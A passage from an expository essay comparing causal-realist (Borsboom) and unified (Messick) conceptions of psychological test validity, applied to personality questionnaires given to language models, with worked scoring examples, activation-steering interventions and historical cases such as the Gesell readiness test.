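# Causal-realist and unified conceptions of test validity, applied to language models

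## What is being asked when a psychological test is given to a language model?

Test validity is the central concept in the theory of psychological testing. Roughly, a test of agreeableness is valid if its scores are informative about agreeableness, but psychologists have argued for a century about how to define validity precisely. Researchers now give personality questionnaires written for people to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and that companies then train further to act as chat assistants. The models fill in the questionnaires without difficulty. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that recent models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but that their scores shift when a prompt assigns them a persona. Whether such a score measures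 anything in the model depends partly on facts about models and partly on what validity means.

### An agreeableness questionnaire, from item to score

Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists most often use to describe people. The others are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. A typical measure is the agreeableness scale of the IPIP-NEO-120, a free questionnaire that Johnson (2014) made by shortening a 300-item one. The scale has 24 items, four for each of six narrower facets: trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty and sympathy. Each item is a short statement, such as "Love to help others", and respondents rate how accurately it describes them, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

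Seven of the 24 items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait. The other 17, including "Insult people" and "Believe that I am better than others", are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates less of it. The items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection. Under its scoring rule, "very accurate" earns 5 points on a forward-keyed item and 1 on a reverse-keyed item, and "very inaccurate" earns the opposite. The scorer adds up the points, so totals range from 24 to 120, with a midpoint of 72.

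To give the questionnaire to a chat model, a researcher first turns each item into a prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from a preamble, the item and a postamble. In one example, the preamble tells the model to answer as someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, the item is "I value cooperation over competition", and the postamble lists the numbers 1 to 5 with their meanings. One model under one fixed prompt yields only one set of answers, which is not enough to compute a correlation, so they varied these biographies and the instructions to get 1,250 sets per model. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) instead treated each of 56 models as a single respondent, used the same wording that people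 see, and put every item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

The model then uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose that for "Insult people" it gives "1" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.2. Sampling draws a token at random with those weights, so a second run may return "2". At "temperature zero", the setting Meyer and colleagues chose, the software always takes the most likely token, here "1". Serapio-García and colleagues generated no text at this step and instead ranked the probabilities of the permitted answers. Either way, an answer of "1" scores 5 points because the item is reverse-keyed.

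Some tests are open-ended. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces an agreeableness vignette in which a housemate uses paint left over from her own bedroom to paint the respondent's room too. The respondent describes how they would feel and what they would do, and somebody has to rate the reply. Whether answers are open-ended or fixed, details that should be irrelevant can change the result. *FATE-5* (2026) notes that personality scores vary with prompt wording and response format, and that widely available items may have appeared in models' training data. Its experiments therefore use one set of inventories to train models and a separate set to evaluate them.

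### What the number might stand for

If a test of agreeableness gives a total of 104, that number is the score. The attribute is agreeableness itself, the property that the test is meant to measure and that the tested person or model may really have. The construct is the theoretical concept of agreeableness that researchers use to interpret the score, and it can be usable whether or not any real attribute corresponds to it. Much writing on testing treats the attribute and the construct as the same thing, but the dispute over validity depends on the difference between them.

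Statisticians usually represent the attribute by a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the analyst infers from the answers. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the number the respondent gives, m is the midpoint of the answer scale (3), and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. θ is the latent trait, b is a response bias (a tendency to give high or low numbers whatever the item is about), and ε is noise. Without noise, a respondent with θ = 4 and no bias answers 4 to "Love to help others" and 2 to "Insult people". A respondent with a middling trait, θ = 3, and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. The answer to either item alone could reflect the trait or the bias, but comparing the two answers separates them.

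On the 24-item scale, however, the bias raises the score on 7 items and lowers it on 17, so the total is 24θ − 10b. A respondent that answers "1" to everything gets 92 points, well on the agreeable side, without responding to the content of any item. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested did give the same number to every item of the 300-item questionnaire.

Reliability is the consistency of a test's measurements. A common index is Cronbach's alpha, which increases as answers to different items rise and fall together and reaches 1 when they agree perfectly. For the 24-item agreeableness scale, Johnson found an alpha of 0.86 among 619,150 people who took the questionnaire online. Language models' answers can be just as consistent even when the score doesn't measure the trait it is named for. Meyer and colleagues found alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 across their models on instruments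 with few or no reverse-keyed items, but consistency fell to about zero on instruments with balanced keying. In the 300-item version of the questionnaire, people who agreed more with the forward-keyed agreeableness items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, as they should (a correlation of −0.69 among 20,993 people). Across the models the correlation was +0.61, because they differed mostly in how high a number they tended to give. Most of the 56 models were open ones with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and the ten proprietary models showed the pattern more weakly, so the figure may not hold for every model.

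Validity is a property beyond reliability that a test, or an interpretation of its scores, has or lacks. Validation is research into whether the test or interpretation is valid. Johnson's comparison of 160 people's agreeableness scores with ratings by their acquaintances was validation. The correlation was 0.25, the lowest of the five traits. What that figure implies about validity depends on how validity is defined.

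### From Kelley to the nomological network

The oldest definition of validity is still the one most people would give. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that the problem of validity is "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure"; Shaw and Crisp (2011) quote the line in their history of the concept, *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. *Clarifying the concept of validity* finds the same idea in Buckingham and Courtis, both writing in 1921. But Kelley's definition gives no procedure for deciding whether a test meets it. Bandalos (2018), in the textbook chapter *Validity*, adds that a test maker can meet it easily. A test maker who defines extraversion as speaking in a loud voice can ask people whether they talk too loudly, and the test will measure exactly what it purports to measure.

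In the following decades, testers preferred a notion of validity they could calculate. They took a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the test was for, and equated validity with the correlation between test and criterion. J. P. Guilford put it bluntly in 1946: "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". This notion, called criterion validity, has a predictive form, which uses a later outcome, such as college grades for an admissions test, and a concurrent form, which uses a measure taken at about the same time, such as the acquaintances' ratings.

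Criterion validity works well enough when the criterion is the thing one cares about. An employer who wants to know which applicants will stay in the job does not need a theory of why the test predicts it. But for most psychological attributes, as Bandalos observes, there is no gold standard, and if there were, the test might hardly be needed. The available criteria are flawed too. Acquaintances who rate a person's kindness see that person only in some settings, and may mistake politeness for kindness. If their ratings disagree with a questionnaire, a correlation coefficient cannot show which is wrong.

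*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. It holds that making clear what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. The system of these laws is called a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). The laws can connect constructs with one another, constructs with observable things, or observable things with one another. They may be merely statistical, but at least some of them must involve something observable.

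A toy network with three constructs, agreeableness, proneness to anger and loneliness, might look like this:

| Law | What it connects |
|---|---|
| More agreeable people anger less easily | Two constructs |
| People who anger easily are lonelier | Two constructs |
| More agreeable people score higher on the questionnaire | A construct and an observable score |
| People who anger easily send more hostile messages when insulted | A construct and observable behaviour |
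| Lonelier people spend more evenings alone | A construct and observable behaviour |

If the links are strong enough, people with high questionnaire scores will send fewer hostile messages when insulted and will spend fewer evenings alone. If researchers check these predictions and they hold, the result supports the whole set of links, including the claim that the questionnaire measures agreeableness. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the questionnaire, the measure of hostility or the theory. No single observation serves as the criterion, and a good test can become more trustworthy than the observations that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and which they now trust more than their own sense of heat.

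The drawback of defining a construct by its network is that the construct is only as clear as the network, and people who accept different networks cannot agree on whether a test is valid. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who means overt assault by "aggressiveness" and another who includes repressed hostility; evidence that persuades one that a test works will persuade the other that it does not. A chat model raises a more basic problem. The human network may include behavior such as spending evenings alone, which a model cannot do, so anyone who wants to use a network to interpret the model's score must first revise at least part of that network.

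Later theorists departed from this position in different ways. In Samuel Messick's unified view, validity is a single overall judgment of how well the evidence and the consequences of testing support the interpretation and use of scores. Denny Borsboom and colleagues returned to a view much closer to Kelley's. On their causal-realist account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in scores.

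### What a researcher can do to a model and not to a person

Replication Index's *Personometrics* (2025), an essay on a psychology blog, says that human personality traits are difficult or impossible to manipulate experimentally, whether to study their effects or to validate measures of them. Psychologists have instead had to rely on correlations, twin studies and the consistency of behaviour across situations.

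Researchers with access to a language model's internals can inspect it in a way they cannot inspect a person. As the model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and researchers can record them. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, used 1,000 short first-person statements for each trait, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. For agreeableness, a statement expressing the trait would be "I like to see the best in others". In one version of their method, they entered each statement as the model's own reply to "Tell me about yourself", recorded the activations and averaged them separately for the two halves. Half the difference between the two averages is a vector that researchers call a direction for the trait.

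They can then add the vector back in while the model is answering something else:

h becomes h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction, and α is a number that sets the strength. If h were only two numbers long, say (2, −1), with v = (0.5, 1) and α = 2, the new activations would be (3, 1). A positive α pushes towards the trait, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero changes nothing. In the units that Blas and colleagues use, α = 1 moves the activations by half the distance between the two averages. This is activation steering by injection. A related operation, removal, deletes the part of h that lies along v. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that the method builds on the hypothesis that models represent high-level concepts as directions. The vector gets its label from the agreeable sentences used to produce it, but this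 does not prove that it carries agreeableness and nothing else.

Steering affects the model only while the researcher is adding the vector. Fine-tuning is further training, for instance on many examples of considerate conversation. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns any input into activations and output, so its effect persists in every later conversation.

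Researchers can copy a model exactly, which helps with both kinds of intervention. They can give the 24 items to a steered copy and an untouched one, with the same wording and at temperature zero, and attribute any difference in the totals to the vector. People can't be copied, and someone who takes a questionnaire twice remembers the first time. Still, the difference shows only that the vector changed the score. Because 17 of the 24 items are reverse-keyed, a vector that only made low numbers more likely would raise the total and look like an increase in agreeableness.

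Using interventions to check a test is an old idea. Cronbach and Meehl thought that retesting people after an experimental intervention was more powerful than retesting them after whatever had happened to them in the meantime. With language models, researchers can also intervene inside the respondent, on its activations and weights. We therefore have to settle which conception of validity, the causal-realist or the unified, the study of models needs, and whether these internal interventions supply evidence that human testing lacks.

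## What does the causal-realist view require of a valid test?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if and only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variation in that attribute causes variation in the test's results. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues for this definition at length. A test cannot measure an attribute that does not exist. If the attribute exists but does not affect the results, the test measures something else or nothing at all.

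He expected many readers to reply that they already teach their students this. But the definition contradicts much of what validity theorists had written in previous decades, and some of its implications are odd enough that even sympathetic readers may hesitate to accept it.

### The definition as a structural model

One can write the definition as an equation for how scores come about:

S = f(A, U)

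S is the score, A is the attribute, and U is everything else that affects the score, such as a headache, a misread item or a liking for high numbers. In a structural model, the right-hand side lists causes of the left-hand side, so if something changed A without changing U, S would change in the way f describes. An ordinary regression equation doesn't imply this, because it describes only which values tend to occur together.

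The existence condition is that A is a real property and not just a letter in the analyst's formula. The causal condition is that f depends on A: at least one change in A, with U fixed, changes S. In the simplest case,

S = c + λA + U

and the causal condition is that λ is not zero.

A score on the agreeableness scale can reveal little about either condition. The total was 24θ − 10b, where θ is the trait and b is response bias. If θ is real and the formula is right, the scale is valid, with λ = 24. Now suppose there is no trait and respondents differ only in bias. Every answer is then 3 + b, and the total is 72 − 10b. Scores still differ between respondents and can be perfectly repeatable. A respondent who answers "1" to everything has a b of −2 and scores 92, the same score an unbiased respondent with a θ of about 3.83 would get if the trait were real.

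The causal condition concerns differences. Borsboom holds that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores, which leaves open what happens inside any one person. He thinks the claim that John's intelligence causes John's IQ score is either meaningless or false.

### Existence, reference and causation

Borsboom mainly objects that validity theorists confuse what exists with how people find out about it. Scientists measure length, blood pressure, brain size and intelligence by procedures that share neither a method nor a line of reasoning, so anyone who looks for the essence of validity in the procedures will keep adding kinds of validity. He argues that the procedures do share the assumption that some attribute helps cause the result.

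On this account, validity is like truth, and validation is like testing a theory. Hathcoat (2013) points out in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* that a test can therefore be valid even if nobody has evidence that it is, and invalid despite evidence that looks strong. Messick defined validity as a judgment about the evidence, whereas Borsboom defines it as the property that people are judging.

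Borsboom also distinguishes a term's meaning from what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but refer to the same planet, Venus. A nomological network can give a term meaning by stating how it relates to other terms, without anyone claiming that the term refers to something real. In Borsboom's example, the network relates higher intelligence to more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. Suppose that scores on an IQ test correlate at .5 with scores on a knowledge test and at −.4 with months spent in prison. The observed pattern matches the theoretical one, and on a strict network account, validity is that match. A psychologist could then say that a test measures attitudes to nuclear energy and also that attitudes do not exist. Borsboom cannot see how both could be true.

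Borsboom's more damaging objection is that psychology's networks specify too little to single out one attribute. Many things besides intelligence go with more knowledge and less crime. The toy network for agreeableness has the same problem, because "whatever goes with less anger and higher questionnaire scores" might describe self-control, or a wish to look good, about as well. Physics may have laws precise enough to single out one quantity, but researchers need to be able to suspect that a test measures something long before they find such laws. Once theorists stop requiring a network, Borsboom argues, they have to let a term like "intelligence" refer to something real. A match between predicted and observed correlations is then evidence that a test is valid, and no longer what makes it valid.

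How far this criticism applies to Cronbach and Meehl depends on how one reads them. Their term "postulated attribute" sounds realist, but their idea that laws fix what a construct is does not. Borsboom grants that their article is ambiguous and that early readers took it both ways. His criticism applies to the reading on which the network of laws alone determines what a construct is. He says a realist reading comes very close to his own view.

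On the causal-realist view, correlating with an attribute is not enough to make a test a valid measure of it. Guilford's rule, that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates, makes nearly every test valid for nearly everything, because correlations are hardly ever exactly zero. Even a perfect correlation would not be enough. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, so readings of one may track readings of the other perfectly. Yet a sound meter does not measure brightness, because the flash does not cause the sound.

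Borsboom adds that height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, although nobody uses a bathroom scale to measure height. This example counts against equating validity with correlation, but it fits his own definition less well than the thunder example does. Taller people weigh more partly because they are taller, so variation in height causes some of the variation in the scale's readings. Taken literally, his definition would therefore make the bathroom scale a valid test of height.

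Correlations also depend on the sample. Suppose that a metre stick measures rods without error. If the rods vary in length, the readings correlate perfectly with the true lengths. If the rods are all equally long, the correlation is strictly undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero, though Borsboom puts it at zero. The stick still gives the right length for each rod. It also still meets the causal condition, which requires only that differences in length, if there are any, produce differences in the readings.

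The structural model shows the same thing for an imperfect test. If A and U are independent, the squared correlation between score and attribute is

r² = λ²Var(A) / (λ²Var(A) + Var(U))

If λ and Var(U) are both 1, the correlation between the attribute and the score is about .89 in a varied group with Var(A) = 4 and about .45 in a more uniform group with Var(A) = 0.25. The effect of the attribute on the score, λ, is the same in both groups.

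### Validity as all or nothing

On this view, validity has no degrees, because differences in the attribute either cause differences in scores or they do not. Cronbach and Meehl thought the task was to state a test's degree of validity as definitely as possible, which Borsboom considers impossible. He imagines two intelligence tests, one with more of its score variance caused by intelligence but biased against women, and the other noisier but unbiased. There is no formula for deciding which is "more valid". He would instead ask first whether a test measures the attribute at all, and then use the statistical theory of testing to determine how well it does.

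On the causal-realist view, reliability has no direct bearing on validity. In traditional theory, the square root of a test's reliability is an upper limit on its correlation with anything else. For the agreeableness scale, whose alpha was 0.86 in Johnson's sample, the limit would be about 0.93. Borsboom accepts this as a limit on prediction but not on validity, so a very noisy test can still be valid. But the notion of reliability depends on validity, because a test can't measure intelligence precisely without measuring intelligence. The high alphas that Meyer and colleagues found for language models therefore indicate precise measurement of a trait only if the models have the trait and it affects their answers.

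On this view, a biased test can still be valid. If an intelligence test also depends on familiarity with English vocabulary, it will put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage, but differences in intelligence may still affect its scores. Likewise, the term −10b in the formula for the agreeableness scale shows that the scale is biased, but the term 24θ is enough to make it valid if it describes something real.

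Validity in this sense is a property of the test. Most theorists since Messick have instead treated it as a property of score interpretations, reasonably enough, since a questionnaire by itself contains no claims. Borsboom's counterexample is a one-item "number test" with the instruction to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets its scores as measuring no psychological attribute. That interpretation is surely valid, even though the test surely isn't. One could reply that theorists only had in mind interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom answers that such an interpretation is valid exactly when it is true, so calling it valid adds nothing to calling it true.

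The definition does not cover tests that exist only to predict something. Borsboom thinks measurement and prediction lead test makers to choose opposite kinds of items. Someone who wants to measure extraversion will choose items that correlate with one another, because they should all reflect the same trait. Someone who wants to predict whether people will join group discussions will prefer items that correlate little, so that each adds new information. An employer may have excellent reasons to use the predictive test, but those reasons are not about validity. Borsboom considers the social consequences of using the test important, but they are not about validity either.

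### A theory of how the answers come about

If validity is causal, tables of correlations are a poor way to investigate it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden recommend that validation research study the processes through which the attribute affects the score. Hathcoat describes their example, a task in which children see a balance scale with weights at various distances from the centre and must say whether it will tip and which way.

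Developmental psychologists have theories about the strategies that children use at different stages. A young child may compare only the number of weights on each arm. If the left arm holds three weights one step from the centre and the right arm holds two weights three steps out, this child will answer "left", while a child who multiplies weight by distance will compare 3 with 6 and answer "right". The two strategies give different answers here, but the same answer when all the weights are at the same distance from the centre. A researcher can therefore choose items on which each strategy leads to its own pattern of right and wrong answers, and check whether children's answers fall into those patterns. The attribute is the strategy, and the theory explains how it produces each response.

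Personality questionnaires rarely come with anything comparable. A theory of how agreeableness leads somebody to choose "very inaccurate" for "Insult people" would have to cover what the person remembers, whom they compare themselves with and how frankly they answer. Borsboom (2006) complains that serious formal modelling of this kind is rare throughout psychology. In his dissertation, he suggests that test developers have to build in most of a test's validity as they construct it. He suspects that natural scientists never needed an elaborate theory of validity because they do not build an instrument without some idea of how it will work.

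Hathcoat objects that Borsboom gives few details about how to establish the causal claim. Researchers commonly test whether a model with a latent variable fits the data, but a good fit does not prove causation, and other models may fit just as well. This is less of a problem for the balance-scale task because its theory makes a separate prediction for every item. For an attribute without such a theory, the definition specifies what would have to be true for a test to be valid but gives little help in finding out whether it is true.

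### The conclusion that Borsboom gave up

Borsboom had recently held a less confident view. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, proposed that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the sentence "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. They then asked what "measure" means, and found that the answer depended on the theory of measurement. For the agreeableness scale, the theories they examined would give the following verdicts:

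| Theory | What measuring is | Verdict on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental measurement theory | Assigning numbers that preserve observed relations between people | Not a measurement, because people with different answer patterns can get the same total |
| Classical test theory | Reflecting a "true score", which is the person's expected score on that same test | Valid, but trivially, because every test measures its own true score |
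| Latent variable theory, with a single latent variable | Depending on that variable and, once it is fixed, on nothing else | Valid only if a trait exists, affects the answers and has no rival such as response bias |

The expected score in classical test theory is an average over imaginary repetitions of the test, with the person's memory erased between them. A language model comes close to meeting that condition when each repetition is a fresh conversation. Classical theorists can avoid triviality by letting the true score track some outside variable, but then they are relying on correlation again. Because neither logic nor evidence determines which theory to choose, *Validity and Truth* concluded that the meaning of validity is partly indeterminate. It added that this conclusion, surprisingly, supported Messick's claim that validity involves norms and values.

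By the time the dissertation appeared, with the article still in press, Borsboom no longer accepted that conclusion and thought some of the theories were better candidates than others. He dismissed classical test theory as statistics without a serious account of measurement. He also argued that fundamental measurement theory becomes very like latent variable theory once its defenders drop the unrealistic requirements that people can observe the relevant relations directly and that experimenters fully control the attribute. Both theories then involve a real attribute with a causal effect on the results.

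This is a good argument for someone who already thinks that psychological tests are supposed to detect something. It will not persuade a strict defender of fundamental measurement theory, who can keep its demands and accept that psychologists have measured almost nothing. Borsboom also dropped the requirement that an item measure only one attribute, which was part of latent variable theory as *Validity and Truth* presented it. Under the later definition, an item can measure any number of attributes.

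Borsboom's later work keeps this definition. *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2011) describes validity as a test's sensitivity to variation in the attribute it targets. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024), which Borsboom wrote with Klaas Sijtsma and Jules Ellis, places less weight on latent variables, treating them as technical tools in advanced applications such as adaptive testing, where a computer chooses each question based on earlier answers. That claim is about the usefulness of the statistics and does not withdraw the account of validity. The larger change concerns which psychological attributes fit the account, and it came from his work on networks of symptoms.

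### Too many causes

Every score has many causes, so by this definition every test is valid for many things, as Borsboom accepts. A plant breeder can compare the genetic quality of grass seeds by the height of the grass. If a gardener has just mown half the lawn, the height also depends on where the mower went, so the test is valid for the presence of lawn mowers too. Similarly, an IQ test is valid for intelligence, motivation, reading ability and dyslexia. To measure only one of these, a researcher must pick a population in which the others do not vary, or block their effects.

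The reply is consistent if we accept that a bathroom scale is a test of height, usable as one among people of identical build. But it makes validity very easy to achieve. Suppose that respondents to the agreeableness scale differ little in the trait, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a great deal in response bias, with a standard deviation of 1. If trait and bias are independent, then under the formula 24θ − 10b the trait accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in totals and bias for about 95 per cent. The scale still counts as valid for agreeableness, but ranking respondents by their totals would mostly rank them by bias. Borsboom would say that the ranking is poor because the measurement is poor, and that measurement quality is a separate question from validity. But measurement quality is what matters to most people who use tests, and a verdict of "valid" does not establish it.

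### Summaries and networks

Some attributes may be summaries of their supposed indicators. Socioeconomic status is the usual example. Researchers compute it from income, education and neighbourhood, so a raise increases a person's status, not the reverse. Borsboom concludes that people construct socioeconomic status rather than measure it. He calls it an index and thinks the choice of components depends on convention and usefulness. Researchers can still ask whether "What is your annual income?" is a valid measure of annual income.

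If agreeableness is only a name for how often someone helps, trusts and gives way, it might be an index too. Borsboom uses a cartoon example to answer people who regard psychological attributes as mere constructions. Suppose someone compares the aggressiveness of Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse by counting aggressive acts in a random five minutes of film. Both characters are invented, and so is their aggression, but the method still presupposes that they differ in their overall rate of aggressive acts and that this difference leads to a difference in the sample.

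The example shows that a constructed attribute can be real enough to measure. It is less clear that the overall rate causes anything. The rate is a total of individual acts, some of which are in the five minutes of film, much as socioeconomic status is a total of income and other components. Borsboom treats the cartoon case as measurement and the economic one as indexing, but he doesn't adequately explain the difference. For agreeableness, a realist would do better to posit more than a rate of kind acts, such as a lasting disposition that helps produce both the acts and the test answers.

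Networks are a harder case because their indicators cause one another. Sleeplessness makes a person tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and trouble at work brings worry and more sleeplessness. A doctor may call this whole pattern depression without assuming that a separate condition causes each symptom. Borsboom has himself done much to develop this approach. *Papers*, the publication list on his website, includes *Psychopathological networks* (2022), which he wrote with Laura Bringmann and others.

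If depression is a network of this kind, a questionnaire's total score is not valid for depression understood as a common cause, because there is no common cause. The item about sleep may still be valid for sleeplessness. "Depression" could instead refer to the state of the whole network, which is real and affects the answers, but researchers would then have to explain why a simple sum is the right way to describe that state. A psychologist can therefore consistently accept the definition of validity and conclude that many familiar tests fail to meet it.

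### Validity before existence

Another challenge concerns whether researchers must establish that an attribute exists before they judge a test of it valid. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, separates construct validity, which a measure has in relation to a construct, from construct legitimacy, which is a feature of the construct itself. Researchers can then examine how well a questionnaire captures a concept while the concept's legitimacy is still in doubt. Some philosophers of science go further and would judge validity first. For example, if changes guided by a customer satisfaction survey increase a company's profits, the company can call the survey valid for that purpose without a theory of what satisfaction is. If many such tests prove useful, and the best explanation involves a real attribute, researchers have grounds to believe the attribute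 exists.

Borsboom answers that a test's usefulness does not show that it measures what it is meant to measure. The Wechsler intelligence test comes in a heavy box that would be useful for hitting people on the head, but no one thinks this bears on whether the test measures intelligence. The example counts only against an unrestricted appeal to usefulness, because defenders of the validity-first order mean usefulness for the test's intended purpose. If a company uses a satisfaction test to raise profits and profits rise, it does not need to settle whether satisfaction exists.

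The order matters when people argue from tests to traits. Personality psychologists sometimes reason that a trait must be real because a valid test of it predicts so much. On the causal-realist definition that argument is circular, because establishing that the test is valid requires establishing that the trait exists. They can still argue from the predictions themselves, but then they have to rule out other explanations of why the test predicts, such as response bias or a different trait. The validity-first philosophers avoid the circle by using a weaker definition of "valid", so a respondent who scores high on a questionnaire they call valid may still lack the attribute it is named after.

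## What does Messick's unified view require, and where do consequences enter?

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, defined validity in a 1989 handbook chapter and restated the definition in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defined it as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people make of test scores and the actions they take because of them. This definition does not require the attribute being tested to exist or to cause the scores. Validity is a matter of degree, and Messick wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that new findings can raise or lower it. Orton, in *Samuel Messick's Consequential Validity*, called this account the "received view".

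### Validity as a property of score meaning

Messick treats validity as a property of the meaning someone gives to a score and of what that meaning implies people should do. He reasons that a score depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the items, so the same test can support an interpretation in one place but not in another.

Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher who has both defended and revised Messick's account, writes in *Evaluating test validity* (2016) that an IQ test might be good enough for research on the long-term effects of foetal alcohol syndrome without being valid for placing children in special education. In the early 1970s a Californian school district used IQ tests to put black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", claiming that children who scored below 75 could not benefit from regular lessons. A court stopped the practice in *Larry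 P. v. Riles* (1972). Shepard argues that the test may have been a valid measure of intelligence elsewhere, but was not valid for determining which children could benefit from regular teaching.

Borsboom bases an objection on a "number test" whose scores are validly interpreted as measuring nothing. This is a problem only for someone who wants to call the test itself valid or invalid. Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance, and a score need not describe a person. His examples include the solidarity of a group and the dropout rate of a school, so his definition does not exclude language models.

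### Two ways for scores to mislead

Messick names two main threats to validity and thinks both affect every test. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A version of Johnson's agreeableness scale with only the trust and sympathy items would not measure modesty, so a trusting, sympathetic braggart would score high.

Construct-irrelevant variance is reliable variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct, such as response bias on the agreeableness scale. Unlike Borsboom, Messick counts this variance against validity. The more of the variation in totals comes from bias, the weaker the case for interpreting the totals as agreeableness.

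Irrelevant features can make a test too hard or too easy for some people. A history test with difficult wording gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of history deserves. A reading test gives people higher scores than they deserve if they already know the passage well. But which features are irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct defined in the American mathematics teachers' standards that Messick cites.

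### Six aspects of the evidence

Messick calls all validity "construct validity" and distinguishes six aspects of it. He meant these as categories of evidence, not separate types of validity.

The content aspect concerns whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts. Shepard's example is a reading test that includes phonics and vocabulary but no comprehension. If researchers used it to compare phonics-only teaching with other methods, the test would leave out much of what the other methods try to teach.

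The substantive aspect requires a theory of how respondents arrive at their answers and evidence that they do arrive at them that way. The theory behind a comprehension test is that people read the passage and answer from what they understood. If people can get reasonably good scores without seeing the passages, as Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993) points out, the scores partly reflect background knowledge or skill at taking tests.

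Scoring rules fall under the structural aspect because the way a test combines answers should match the structure of the construct. Suppose one student scores 10 out of 10 on factoring and 2 out of 10 on fractions, and another scores 6 on each. Both total 12, but a calculus course that requires both skills may suit only the second student.

The generalizability aspect concerns how far an interpretation extends beyond the particular tasks, occasions, raters and groups tested. A pupil who spends an afternoon on one laboratory experiment reveals a lot about how they handle that experiment and less about their ability in science. Several short tasks would cover more of the subject in less depth, and Messick thinks test designers have to balance depth against breadth.

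For the external aspect, researchers check whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts. American schools have used the Gesell School Readiness Screening Test, which supposedly measures "developmental maturity", to judge whether children are ready for kindergarten. Shepard reports that its scores correlated at .64 with a set of tasks based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development. This is convergent evidence, because the two tests should agree. But the scores correlated almost as strongly, at .61, with an intelligence test, so the discriminant evidence, which should distinguish maturity from intelligence, is poor.

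The consequential aspect covers the values implied by an interpretation and the effects of using the test. For example, if a college admissions test adds a writing sample, schools may start to teach more writing. A test maker who promises this benefit should look for evidence of it.

Messick does not require any one form of evidence. Researchers who have too few people for a good correlational study, or who lack a trustworthy criterion, can rely more on other evidence, but they have to argue convincingly that their evidence is enough.

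### The four-cell matrix

Messick also organised validity in a matrix, of which Messick (1981), in *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests*, gave an early form. It crosses two ways of justifying a test, by evidence and by consequences, with two things people do with scores, interpreting them and using them. The 1995 version is cumulative:

| | Interpreting scores | Using scores |
|---|---|---|
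| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance to the purpose and utility |
| Consequences | Construct validity, plus value implications | All of these, plus social consequences |

The Gesell test illustrates all four cells. The evidence for its interpretation includes the two correlations, which leave it unclear whether the test measures maturity or something close to intelligence. The value implications come partly from the label "developmental maturity", which suggests biological growth, so parents and teachers find it reasonable that a child with a low score should simply wait a year. If they thought of it as a kind of IQ test, they might instead ask what the child has had a chance to learn.

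The evidence for using the test must show that low scorers who wait a year do better than they would have done without waiting, not just that scores correlate with later school performance. Shepard reports that studies comparing such children found no academic benefit from the extra year. The same studies found some emotional harm, which belongs in the cell for social consequences.

Messick admitted that the cells of his matrix overlap, since consequences are a form of evidence and interpreting a test is a way of using it. Shepard agrees with the substance of his view but came to call the matrix a mistake. She objects that it lets researchers treat the first cell as the scientific part and never get to the others. She would start instead by asking what people claim a testing practice does, and prioritize the evidence that bears on those claims.

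### When harm counts against validity

In his 1995 article, Messick explicitly denies that a test is invalid just because it has bad consequences. Harm counts against validity if it results from a flaw in the measurement, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If it results from an accurate description of people, Messick regards it as a problem of social policy. He is often misread on this point, partly because the article also describes validity as a summary of both the evidence for interpreting and using scores and the actual and potential consequences of doing so.

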